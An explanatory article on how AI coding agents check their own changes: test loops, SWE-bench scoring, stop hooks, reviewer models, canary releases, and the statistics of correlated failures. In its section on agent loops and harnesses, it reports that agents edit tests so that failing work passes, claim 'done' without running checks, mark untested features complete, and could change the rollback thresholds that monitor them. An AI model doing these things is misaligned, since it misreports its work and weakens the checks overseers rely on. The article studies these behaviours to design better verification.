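# How AI agents check their own changes, and the limits of self-verification

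## What it means to check that a change worked

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell or a web browser, over many steps. Software companies use agents to edit programs, change server settings and repair broken services. After each change, somebody has to check whether it worked. Often the agent does this itself by running a test or looking at the running system, then continues working or reports that the job is done. This checking is called verification, or self-verification when the agent that made the change does it.

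A harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is the program that runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and determines when a task is over. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. How an agent checks its work also depends on both. One harness may keep a task open until a test has run, while another ends the task when the model reports that it is done.

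Checking mattered less when language models only suggested lines of code for a programmer to read. Agents now work for hours at a time, and at some companies they write much of the code, so there is far more to check, and a change wrongly judged to work can reach a live system before anyone has looked at it. The models are also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test with 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also judged many of those tasks faulty, so these figures are rough.

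### A timeout in a payment service

In an invented example, an online shop runs a payment service that charges customers' cards, issues refunds and records both in a database. Some customers are getting errors at the checkout. The company's agent reads the logs and finds that the service waits only two seconds for the database to answer, while some answers take five seconds at busy hours. The agent raises this limit, called the timeout, to thirty seconds and restarts the service to apply the change. It then sends a request to the service's health check, gets back a success code and reports that it has fixed the checkout errors.

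Meanwhile, refunds have begun to fail. They run as background jobs, and a scheduler stops any job after ten seconds. The first database query of a refund often hangs, for an old reason that nobody has investigated. Under the two-second timeout this did no harm, because the job abandoned the query and tried again, usually successfully. Under the new timeout, the job is still waiting on its first query when the scheduler stops it. The scheduler logs no error, and the customer doesn't get the refund.

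The agent told no lie about what it did. The service restarted and the health check passed. But "fixed" bundles together five claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

1. The check ran.
2. The check passed.
3. The behaviour that the agent set out to change is now right.
4. The rest of the system still works.
5. It will all go on working under heavy load and after a restart.

Whether a check ran belongs on the list because a command can stop immediately when a file is missing, some test programs exit without an error even when they find no tests, and an agent can report a check it never started. In the payment service, the harness recorded the request and the reply, so the check did run.

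The reply was a success code, so the check passed too. How much a pass shows depends on what the check tests. A health check is an automatic probe that reports whether a running system is working. Other programs use the result, for example to choose which copies of a service should receive traffic. *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks* (Nolan, 2022) describes checks ranging from an address that always returns the success code, which shows only that the process is running, to checks that test the databases and services a program depends on or run a demanding computation from end to end. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has separate checks for whether a program has started, whether it is alive rather than stuck beyond recovery, and whether it can take requests. The basic probe in Microsoft's ready-made health checks tests no particular dependency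 or subsystem unless a developer adds a check for it.

The shop's health check is the simplest kind, and it also passed throughout the checkout errors because the service was running the whole time. A check that gives the same result before and after a repair is hardly evidence that the repair worked.

To learn whether the checkout now works, somebody has to make a payment while the database is slow and see whether the charge goes through. Programmers commonly use two kinds of test. A unit test calls a small piece of a program, often a single function, with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Here, it could confirm that the service reads the number thirty from its settings. An end-to-end test runs the whole system as a user would. Here, it would buy a test item with a test card, then look for the charge in the database. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its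 example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The payment agent checked neither a payment nor the database, so it has no grounds for saying that its repair works, though the repair may well be sound.

The refunds are a regression, meaning behaviour that worked until a change broke it. The usual guard against regressions is continuous integration, an automatic system that builds a program and runs its tests whenever a developer submits a change. It can only catch what the tests cover. If the shop has refund tests but they all use a stand-in database that answers at once, they would produce a false green, which is a check that passes although the change is wrong. It is also quite possible that no test ran, since a setting altered directly on a live server may bypass continuous integration.

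That leaves load and restarts, where a longer timeout carries a danger of its own. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its book on running large services, works through the arithmetic. A server has a fixed number of threads, each of which can deal with one request at a time, and a request that waits for an answer keeps its thread occupied. The number of threads the service needs is therefore:

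(stuck requests per second × timeout) + (normal requests per second × normal duration)

In Google's example, a server has 1,000 threads and receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy at any moment. If 5% of requests begin to hang and the timeout is 100 seconds, the stuck requests alone would occupy 5,000 threads (50 requests a second × 100 seconds), and the healthy ones would need another 95. The server has only 1,000 threads, so it can handle 19.6% of its traffic, and about four in five requests fail.

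If the payment service were in the same position, stuck requests would occupy 100 threads under the old two-second timeout, for a total of 195, and the other customers would notice nothing. With a thirty-second timeout, the total would be 1,595, and by the same calculation only about 63% of requests would get through. A single request to the health check on a quiet afternoon would not reveal any of this. Google does not recommend very short timeouts either, because they make slow but legitimate requests fail every time, which is how the shop's trouble started.

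Programs often respond slowly just after they start, and a service that normally answers most requests from a cache, a store of recent results, has to do the full work for every request while the cache is empty. It may therefore be unable to handle its usual traffic just after a restart. If the agent edited the setting only on the running machine, the next release of the program could also change it back to two seconds. Most health checks run at intervals, as Nolan notes, so even with a good check, a service that fails between two runs may keep receiving requests for a while.

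### How tests score a patch

Researchers need more than a success code from a running process to know whether an agent's change worked. They usually score a patch, a set of edits to a program submitted as one change, with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which represent the problem the patch should solve, must fail before the change and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests must pass both before and after, and they guard against regressions. For the payment service, a purchase with a five-second database delay would make a good fail-to-pass test, and a refund whose first query hangs would make a good pass-to-pass test.

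The best-known use of this method is SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposals to change a program, and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that edited the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying the human programmer's repair, and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing. After they also removed cases with installation or runtime errors, 2,294 tasks remained.

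For each task the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests that will score its work, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, which makes them hidden tests. The agent can still write and run tests of its own. When it has finished, the scoring program goes through these steps:

1. It resets the code to its state before the repair and installs it.
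2. It adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch.
3. It runs the tests and reads the result of each one from the log.
4. It marks the task as resolved only if every listed test of both groups appears in the log and passed.

There is no partial credit. A patch scores zero if the program cannot apply it, even after automatically trying to fix its format. A test that is missing from the log counts as failed, so a test that did not run is not mistaken for one that passed. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a typical task has only one test of whether the agent solved the problem.

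Jimenez and colleagues also name the ways in which a patch can fall short, and the names keep apart two things that a bare "failed" would mix up:

| | All pass-to-pass tests pass | Some pass-to-pass tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| All fail-to-pass tests pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| Some fail-to-pass tests pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| No fail-to-pass test passes | No-op | Regression |

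If the longer timeout does fix the checkout, the agent's change belongs under "breaking resolved" because it solved the problem but damaged something else. But it will be classified that way only if somebody has written the refund test and put it on the list. Otherwise the change counts as "resolved", despite the lost refunds. SWE-bench has this kind of gap by design, since it runs only the tests in the files that the original programmer's test changes touched. Brand and Denain (2025) observe in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

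Much research uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected them after 93 software developers had screened a larger sample for vague issue descriptions and tests that reject valid solutions. The subset is now less trusted for ranking the newest models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because some tests still rejected correct patches and some solutions had appeared in models' training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which scores patches in the same way, as the replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation. The SWE-bench Verified tasks are still useful for studying self-verification, because researchers can compare an agent's conclusion about its patch with the results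 of tests the agent had never seen.

### Before and after, by the agent and by others

The agent could have avoided some of the trouble in the payment service without running any test. Before changing the setting, it could have searched the code for everything that depends on the database timeout, found the refund jobs, and noticed that thirty seconds is longer than ten. That is planning, which means reasoning about a change before it exists, while verification looks at what happened afterwards. An agent needs both, because it can plan well and still type the new number into the wrong file, or run a test purchase and miss a problem with refunds because nobody thought to check them. A fail-to-pass test belongs to both stages, because its pass after the change means little unless somebody saw it fail before.

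It also matters who checks the change. A self-test is a check that the agent chooses, writes or runs on its own change. The request to the health check was a self-test because the agent chose it as proof of its repair, even though the company's engineers had built the health check long before. Independent review is a judgment by a person, model or program that did not make the change.

"Independent" can mean several things. The reviewer may be the same model in a new session that does not contain the conversation in which the change was made, or it may be a different model. It may have information that the agent lacked, as hidden tests in effect do. Or the agent may have no power to edit or skip the check, as with a continuous-integration rule that blocks a release until the tests pass. A check can be independent in one of these ways without the others. A new session of the same model, given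 only the patch and the original complaint, would not start from the assumption that the timeout was the whole problem, but it would have no more information about the ten-second limit on refund jobs than the first session did. A customer support clerk who could not read the patch would still learn within the hour, from messages about missing refunds, that something had gone wrong.

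## How agents are made to check their own changes

To fix a bug, a coding agent usually works in a loop. It edits the program, runs a test, reads the output and edits again. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex, both publish detailed advice on setting up this loop. This advice comes from the companies that sell the tools. It shows what they intend, but contains almost no measurements of how often the checks catch mistakes.

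### The loop

For a bug fix, Anthropic recommends that the agent first reproduce the bug as a test, run the test and confirm that it fails for the expected reason. The engineer saves that test in the project's history and only then asks the agent to make it pass without editing it. Once this narrow test passes, the agent runs the wider test suite to look for regressions. As pseudocode:

```
write a test that reproduces the fault
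run it, and rewrite it until it fails for the right reason   (1)
repeat, up to a fixed number of attempts:
    edit the program
    run the narrow test
    if it fails: read the output and try again               (2)
    run the wider test suite
    if it fails: read the output and try again               (3)
    report "done", show the test output, and stop            (4)
report "not done" and stop                                   (5)
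```

The agent stops when both sets of tests pass in the same attempt, or when it runs out of attempts. The numbers mark the places where the loop can go wrong:

1. The test may fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the fault, such as a misspelt file name. It will then pass as soon as the agent corrects the spelling.
2. The agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test instead of the program.
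3. The suite may contain no test of the behaviour that the edit broke, or the agent may dismiss a real failure as an unrelated problem and carry on.
4. The agent can report "done" without having run the tests, or after a last edit that it did not test.
5. The attempts may run out while the program is half changed, and the agent may describe that state as finished.

The payment agent could have followed this loop exactly and still lost the refunds. The test purchase with a slow database would fail before the change and pass after it, any refund tests that use a stand-in database would also pass, and the agent would report "done". Anthropic describes a test that existed before the repair, and that the agent could not rewrite, as proof that the bug is gone, but this is true only for the case tested, which here is a purchase with a five-second delay.

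Many sessions have no such explicit stopping rule. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, Claude stops when the work looks done. If it has no check to run, Claude can judge the work only by its appearance.

### From research method to trained habit

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of the loop. The model runs the program it has just written, explains the code in plain language, and then uses the explanation and the test results to correct it. This raised accuracy by up to 12% on problems that came with unit tests. On database queries without tests, where the model had only its own explanation to work from, accuracy rose by 2–3%.

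*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), added a memory of failed attempts. After each failure, the model wrote a short note on what had gone wrong, and this note was included in the prompt for the next attempt. The model also wrote the unit tests used to judge whether an attempt had failed. GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with Reflexion and 80% without it. On MBPP, a similar set, it did slightly worse with Reflexion (77% against 80%). Shinn and colleagues attributed this to the model's own tests, which let wrong programs through more often than on HumanEval.

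Coding agents have since made the loop routine, and developers now train models on its results, usually with reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a programming task with hidden tests and lets it make several attempts, each a complete run of edits and commands. A program scores each attempt, commonly with 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any test fails. In one common scheme, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely.

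Training can teach an agent to run tests without rewarding testing directly. An agent that runs a test, sees a mistake and corrects it will pass more often than one that submits its first draft, so over many tasks the model learns to run tests. When OpenAI introduced Codex in May 2025, it said it had trained the underlying model to run tests repeatedly until they passed. This kind of training also rewards attempts that get the tests to pass without fixing anything.

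### Telling the agent which tests to run

An agent that tests its work by habit still needs to know which commands a particular project uses. Developers put these in an instruction file, a text file that the harness loads into every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and Codex reads AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that the file list the commands for building and testing the program and define what "done" means. Anthropic's sample file also forbids the agent to skip or delete a failing test, and requires it to paste the output of every check before it reports a task complete. Anthropic advises engineers to combine their checks into one command that returns a non-zero exit code on failure. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero means success.

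The file can also specify when a narrow test is enough. *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the instructions in OpenAI's own Codex project have the agent run only the interface's tests after a change to the user interface, but the full suite after a change to shared or core code. In the projects for its agent-building software, OpenAI requires the agent to call a verification "skill", a stored procedure for checking the work, if a change affects the code, tests, examples or build. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes a ready-made skill that builds the program, runs it and observes the change in action. Members of the Claude Code team chain it to other skills, so that the agent looks for bugs, tidies the code and then tests the result from end to end.

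All of this is advice that the model can ignore. Anthropic warns that Claude overlooks rules when the file is too long. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports similar trouble at OpenAI. His team had Codex write every line of an internal product, which grew to about a million lines in five months. The team first tried one large AGENTS.md, but Codex missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones. The team then replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Even when given a short, clear instruction to run the tests, an agent can still report success without running them.

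### Blocking completion until the tests pass

A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, whatever the model does. A team can run its tests from a Stop hook, which runs when the model has finished responding and is about to return control to the user. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude Code lets the agent stop if the hook's script exits with code 0. If the script exits with code 2, the harness blocks the stop and passes the script's error message to the model, which has to keep working. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar hook in Codex, where a "block" decision also makes the agent continue.

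This check runs without the model having to start it, but an agent can still finish with failing tests. Claude Code treats most exit codes other than 2 as errors in the hook itself, and by default it shows a notice and lets the agent stop. Many test programs return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only runs the test command would let a failing change through unless the team converts the 1 to a 2 or sets the hook to block on any failure.

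Claude Code also overrides the hook after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row without the model using a tool in between. Users can raise this limit, but without one, a check that can never pass would keep the session going indefinitely. Anthropic suggests avoiding the limit by having the script check a flag that shows whether it has already sent the agent back, and exit early if it has. A script that does exactly this blocks only once, so the agent can stop on its next attempt even if the tests still fail.

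According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a user must review and approve a hook's exact definition before Codex can run it. If a team changes the definition of its completion check, Codex prints a warning at startup and skips the check until the user approves the new version. Organisations can avoid this with centrally managed hooks, which need no approval and which users cannot switch off from the hook menu.

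Another hook, which Anthropic recommends, blocks edits to test files while the agent is fixing a bug, because otherwise the agent can weaken the tests that check its work. The hook has to cover shell commands as well as the editing tool, since Claude can change a file with either. For rules that must be checked against every change, Anthropic suggests a further hook that scans the project's files at the end of each turn. OpenAI describes the Codex hook that screens tool calls as a guardrail and not a complete barrier, since Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

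### Looking at the running program

A test suite can pass even when a button on the page does nothing. For visual work, Anthropic advises engineers to give Claude a picture of the intended design and a tool for taking screenshots. Claude builds the page, takes a screenshot, compares it with the picture and adjusts the code, usually for two or three rounds.

Lopopolo's team went further and let Codex operate the product in a browser. For each change, Codex starts a separate copy of the application, records the state of the page, performs the action that causes the fault and records the page again. It then edits the code, restarts the application and repeats the action until the fault is gone. Codex can also record videos of the failure and the repair. The copy has its own logs and performance measurements, so when an engineer asks Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds,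 Codex can measure whether it does. The harness deletes the copy and its logs and measurements when the task ends. For the payment service, a copy like this would reveal the refund problem only if somebody had also reproduced the slow first query and the ten-second scheduler.

Anthropic turned to browser testing after watching agents work on large projects over many sessions. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary by ericfode, reports that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from end to end, and that later sessions saw the progress so far and wrongly declared the whole project finished. In response, Anthropic kept the project's state in files, including a progress log and a machine-readable list of features, as Ahmed describes in *Anthropic's Agent Harness Design Changed How I Think*. Every feature starts out marked as failing, and the agent has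 to test it in the browser before changing that entry. The agent still makes the change itself, so the list records the agent's own judgments.

An agent using a browser tool cannot detect everything a user would notice. The tool in Anthropic's early harness did not show the browser's own pop-up alerts. When Anthropic later had agents build a music program, the agents could inspect its controls but could not hear the music.

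### Handing the judgment to another model

Claude Code's `/goal` command has a second, smaller model decide when to stop, instead of the model that did the work. The user writes a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to the smaller model, which returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If the condition is not yet met, the agent takes another turn, using the smaller model's reason as guidance. But Anthropic notes that this evaluator runs no commands and opens no files. It can judge only what has appeared in the conversation, so if the agent ran the wrong tests and they passed, the evaluator may not detect the mistake.

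Another kind of hook, which Anthropic labels experimental, starts a second agent that can search the code and run commands before it decides. By default, this agent has 60 seconds and up to 50 rounds of tool use.

A reviewer in a fresh context is usually a subagent, a separate model session that the main agent starts for one job. It receives the patch and the criteria for judging it, but deliberately none of the reasoning behind the patch. Anthropic argues that the assumptions that led to a mistake would also make it harder to see, so the reviewer should not inherit them. Experiments on self-review have tested this argument. The main agent receives the reviewer's findings, fixes what it accepts and can ask for another review. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work. If the agent acts on all of them, it adds needless code and tests for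 situations that cannot arise, so Anthropic advises users to ask only for problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

Anthropic has also built a harness in which separate agents write and judge the program throughout a long project. A planner first expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator then builds one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests each in the running application by clicking through it, calling its interfaces and checking the database. Before coding each feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the two agents exchange files until they agree on what counts as done. For the level editor in a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator scores the work in areas such as functionality and code quality, and work that falls below the minimum in any area goes back to the generator.

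At first, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real faults, it often decided they were minor and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before he found its judgments reasonable. He thinks a separate evaluator is much easier to make sceptical than the agent that wrote the code, but he bases this on his experience with a few projects. On the game-making program, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. With a newer model, he had the evaluator check the work only at the end of the run, because the generator could do more without help. He found the evaluator worth its cost only on tasks that were still at the limit of the model's ability.

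The devices also differ in who controls the check:

| Device | Who chooses the check | Who runs it | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The team | The agent | The agent |
| Stop hook with a test script | The team | The harness | The harness, from the exit code |
| Browser or screenshot check | The engineer sets the target, and the agent usually picks the steps | The agent | The agent |
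| `/goal` condition | The user | The agent | A smaller model, from the conversation |
| Reviewer in a fresh context | The user or the main agent, through the criteria | The reviewer | The reviewer, then the main agent |
| Generator and evaluator | Both agents, by agreement | The evaluator | The evaluator, then the generator |

The script in a Stop hook is the only check here that doesn't need a model to choose, run or interpret it. But it detects only the problems it was written to check for. If the team's tests leave out refunds, the hook will always let the agent stop with refunds broken.

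### Checking during the release

Most of these checks happen before a change reaches users, on a developer's machine or a separate copy of the program. Some teams deliberately rely less on them. Lopopolo's team lets agents merge changes with few blocking checks and no required human review, reasoning that with so many changes, delaying them does more harm than correcting mistakes later. He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team producing fewer changes. A team that works this way has to notice faults soon after release and be able to undo the changes that caused them.

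Online services have long had tools for checking changes as they are released, and these tools can check an agent's changes the same way as anyone else's. In Kubernetes, the first step is a readiness probe, which tests whether a program can take requests. During a normal update, Kubernetes starts a copy of the new version and sends it traffic only once the probe succeeds. It replaces the old copies a few at a time. If the new copies never become ready, the update stalls and the remaining old copies keep serving. Kubernetes reports the stalled update after a deadline, ten minutes by default, but does not return to the old version on its own.

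A canary release also tests a change under real use. The release system sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 5%, to the new version and monitors its error rate and response times. If they stay within the operators' limits, the system raises the share in steps until the new version handles everything. If they exceed the limits, it sends all the traffic back to the old version (an automatic rollback). The operators choose the measurements and limits, and the release system applies them without involving the agent that wrote the change.

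With little traffic, the comparison is unreliable. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 payments an hour and 2% normally fail. A canary with 5% of the traffic handles 50 payments an hour, so it should see about one failure. If the system rolls back at two failures, the chance of cancelling a perfectly sound release in the first hour is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 26%

If a faulty release doubles the failure rate to 4%, the first hour has at least two failures only about 60% of the time, so the system misses the fault the other 40%. Over a full day, the expected number of failures is 24 without the fault and 48 with it, which is a much easier difference to detect, but by then the fault has been affecting customers all day.

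Even a long canary release might not reveal the refund problem, because the stopped refund jobs log no errors. The error rate might well fall, since the checkout now works. To see the problem, the operators would need to watch the number of completed refunds. Rolling back would restore the two-second timeout but would not pay the customers still waiting, so somebody would have to find the lost refunds and run them again. If the agent changes the timeout directly on the live servers, as it did in the example, the change may never go through a staged release.

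The release system is an independent check only if the agent cannot change it. On Lopopolo's project, Codex wrote the tests, the continuous-integration settings, the release tools and the definitions of the dashboards for monitoring the live system. An agent with that much access can also change the error rate that triggers a rollback.

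## What a passed check can prove

A test suite, a Stop hook and a canary release all end in a pass or a fail, and a pass proves less than a fail. A failed test refund means that something is wrong with the payment service or the test, while a successful one shows only that one refund of one amount went through once. The best-known version of this point is from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

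*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra, in the same essay, said a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the number of inputs is finite. A function of two true-or-false values needs only four tests. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many for any computer to try. The payment service's behaviour depends on timing as well as inputs, which is why refunds fail only when the first database query hangs.

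Passed tests can still support a claim about how often a program fails, if testers draw the inputs at random in the same proportions as in real use. If a program fails once in 1,000 requests, its chance of passing n random tests is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 1% at about 4,600 tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) therefore write in *Modelling software design diversity* that 99% confidence in a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 requests requires 4,600 tests without a failure. The same confidence in a rate of no more than one in 10,000 requires 46,000 tests, and engineers completed such a series on the reactor protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

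Agents work with far fewer tests. The median SWE-bench task has 52. Even if those were a random sample of real use, passing them all would support only the claim that the program fails on less than about 8.5% of requests. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and colleagues say the cautious course is to treat the program as new after each repair and ignore the tests it passed before.

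### Where the expected result comes from

A test compares what a program did with what it should have done. Programmers call the source of the expected result the test oracle. Anyone can see that a crash is a failure without reading a specification, and when behaviour should stay the same, the old version of the program can supply the expected results. New behaviour has no old version to compare against, so somebody has to read the request and decide what the right result is.

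When an agent writes both the code and the test, both depend on the same decision about what the code should do. Suppose a customer returns one of two items, and the agent assumes that the refund should include the delivery fee. It writes code that refunds the fee and a test that expects the fee, so the test passes. If the shop's policy is to keep the fee, the passed test shows only that the code does what the agent intended. An agent can also run its new code and copy the output into the test as the expected result. Such a test may catch a later regression, but it isn't evidence that the current output is right.

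Littlewood and colleagues note that deciding whether a program has failed usually requires a specification complete enough to judge its output for every possible demand. Bug reports are rarely that complete. One old way around this is to have two teams write the program separately, run both versions on many inputs and trust the output wherever they agree, so that nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes this as a common argument for writing safety-critical programs twice. The argument holds only if the two teams rarely make the same mistake.

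### How far a green result should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a passed check on the odds that a change is correct:

odds after green = odds before × (chance of green if the change is correct ÷ chance of green if it is wrong)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of an agent's changes to the payment service are correct. The odds that a change is correct are the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong, or 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A strong test suite passes 95% of correct changes and 10% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5, to 14.25, which is a 93% chance of being correct. A weak suite passes 98% of correct changes but also 70% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.4, to 2.1, which is a 68% chance.

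| Check | Passes if the change is correct | Passes if it is wrong | Chance correct after green | Chance correct after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong suite | 95% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| Weak suite | 98% | 70% | 68% | 9% |
| Health check that always passes | 100% | 100% | 60% | never red |

A failed test run means almost the same thing whether the suite is weak or strong, but a pass from the strong suite is better evidence that the code is correct. The numbers illustrate Dijkstra's point that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. A team that has seen its weak suite catch real bugs may therefore trust that suite's passes too much.

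The chance that a wrong change passes is also the hardest number in the table to estimate, because a wrong change that passes looks just like a correct one until something breaks. Researchers have estimated it by scoring agents' own tests against hidden tests. The chance that a passing change is correct also depends on how often the agent gets that kind of task right. If it gets only one change in ten right, a pass from the same strong suite raises the chance that a change is correct to just 51%.

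Retries also make a passing result weaker evidence that a change is correct. Suppose an agent makes five attempts, all wrong in unrelated ways, and each has a 10% chance of passing the strong suite. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An agent that stops at the first pass will then report that wrong attempt as its repair.

Running the weak suite a second time adds almost no evidence, because the same tests on the same code nearly always give the same result. Multiplying the ratios for two green results would wrongly raise the chance of a correct change to 75%. The ratios can be multiplied only if a wrong change that has passed one check is no more likely than other wrong changes to pass the next. For an author and a checker, this means the checker must be no worse at spotting mistakes on the tasks where the author tends to make them.

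### Why separate people fail on the same inputs

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers who built flight controls and reactor protection systems favoured N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other and the finished system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million.

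Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this multiplication is wrong even when the teams really do work apart. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. Now pick two of the programs at random, without letting one choice affect the other. On a given input both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use:

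P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. The first term is the result under independence, and the variance is added to it.

Suppose that every programmer has a 0.4 chance of failing each task in the difficult half and never fails a task in the other half. Two programmers who don't copy from each other will both fail on 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 of all tasks. That is twice the 0.2² = 0.04 that independence would predict from their average failure rate of 0.2. If the first programmer fails a task, it must belong to the difficult half, so the second programmer's chance of failing it is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

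The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally difficult. Keeping teams apart therefore cannot by itself make their failures independent. High quality does not make them independent either. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which no program fails on 98.98% of inputs and the average failure rate is two in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would mean a reduction of more than 100,000 times. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose this distribution of difficulty for illustration, since nobody had measured a real one.

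Voting can even make errors more likely. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a majority vote of three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

This old result is practical again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with this. If one model writes all the versions, θ(x) is the share of its attempts that fail on input x. Taking a vote among more attempts can correct the model's occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help on inputs where the model usually fails.

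Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to work in different ways, for example in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other:

P(A and B both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. When it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

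Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the argument from writing programs to checking them. They replaced the difficulty of an input with the chance that a given checking procedure misses a given fault. Repeating one procedure is then never better than it would be if its runs missed faults independently, and it is nearly always worse, because a fault that escaped the first time is probably one the procedure is bad at finding. Two different procedures can do better than they would if they missed faults independently. Littlewood and colleagues thought this unlikely for two versions of a program but more plausible for two kinds of checking.

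The same algebra applies to an author and a checker. In the example above, the author gets 40% of the difficult tasks wrong and none of the easy ones. The three checkers below all miss 20% of mistakes on average across the two kinds of task:

| Checker | Misses on difficult tasks | Misses on easy tasks | Tasks with a wrong change that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same weaknesses as the author | 40% | 0% | 8% |
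| Is equally good everywhere | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Has the opposite weaknesses | 0% | 40% | 0% |

So a checker's average accuracy is a poor guide to its value for a particular author. At the shop, a simple script that compares approved refunds with the money that left the bank account would miss most programming mistakes, but it would find the lost refunds on the first day. A second reading of the patch by the same model might well miss them.

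### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data and decide, from 15 conditions, whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and agreed not to discuss the project. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

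Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth, which they called the gold program. It had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, there would have been about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the data would have supported a far stricter one.

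Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings that the 200 tests had not caught. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle between them either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. A common teacher did not explain the pattern either, since in their preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

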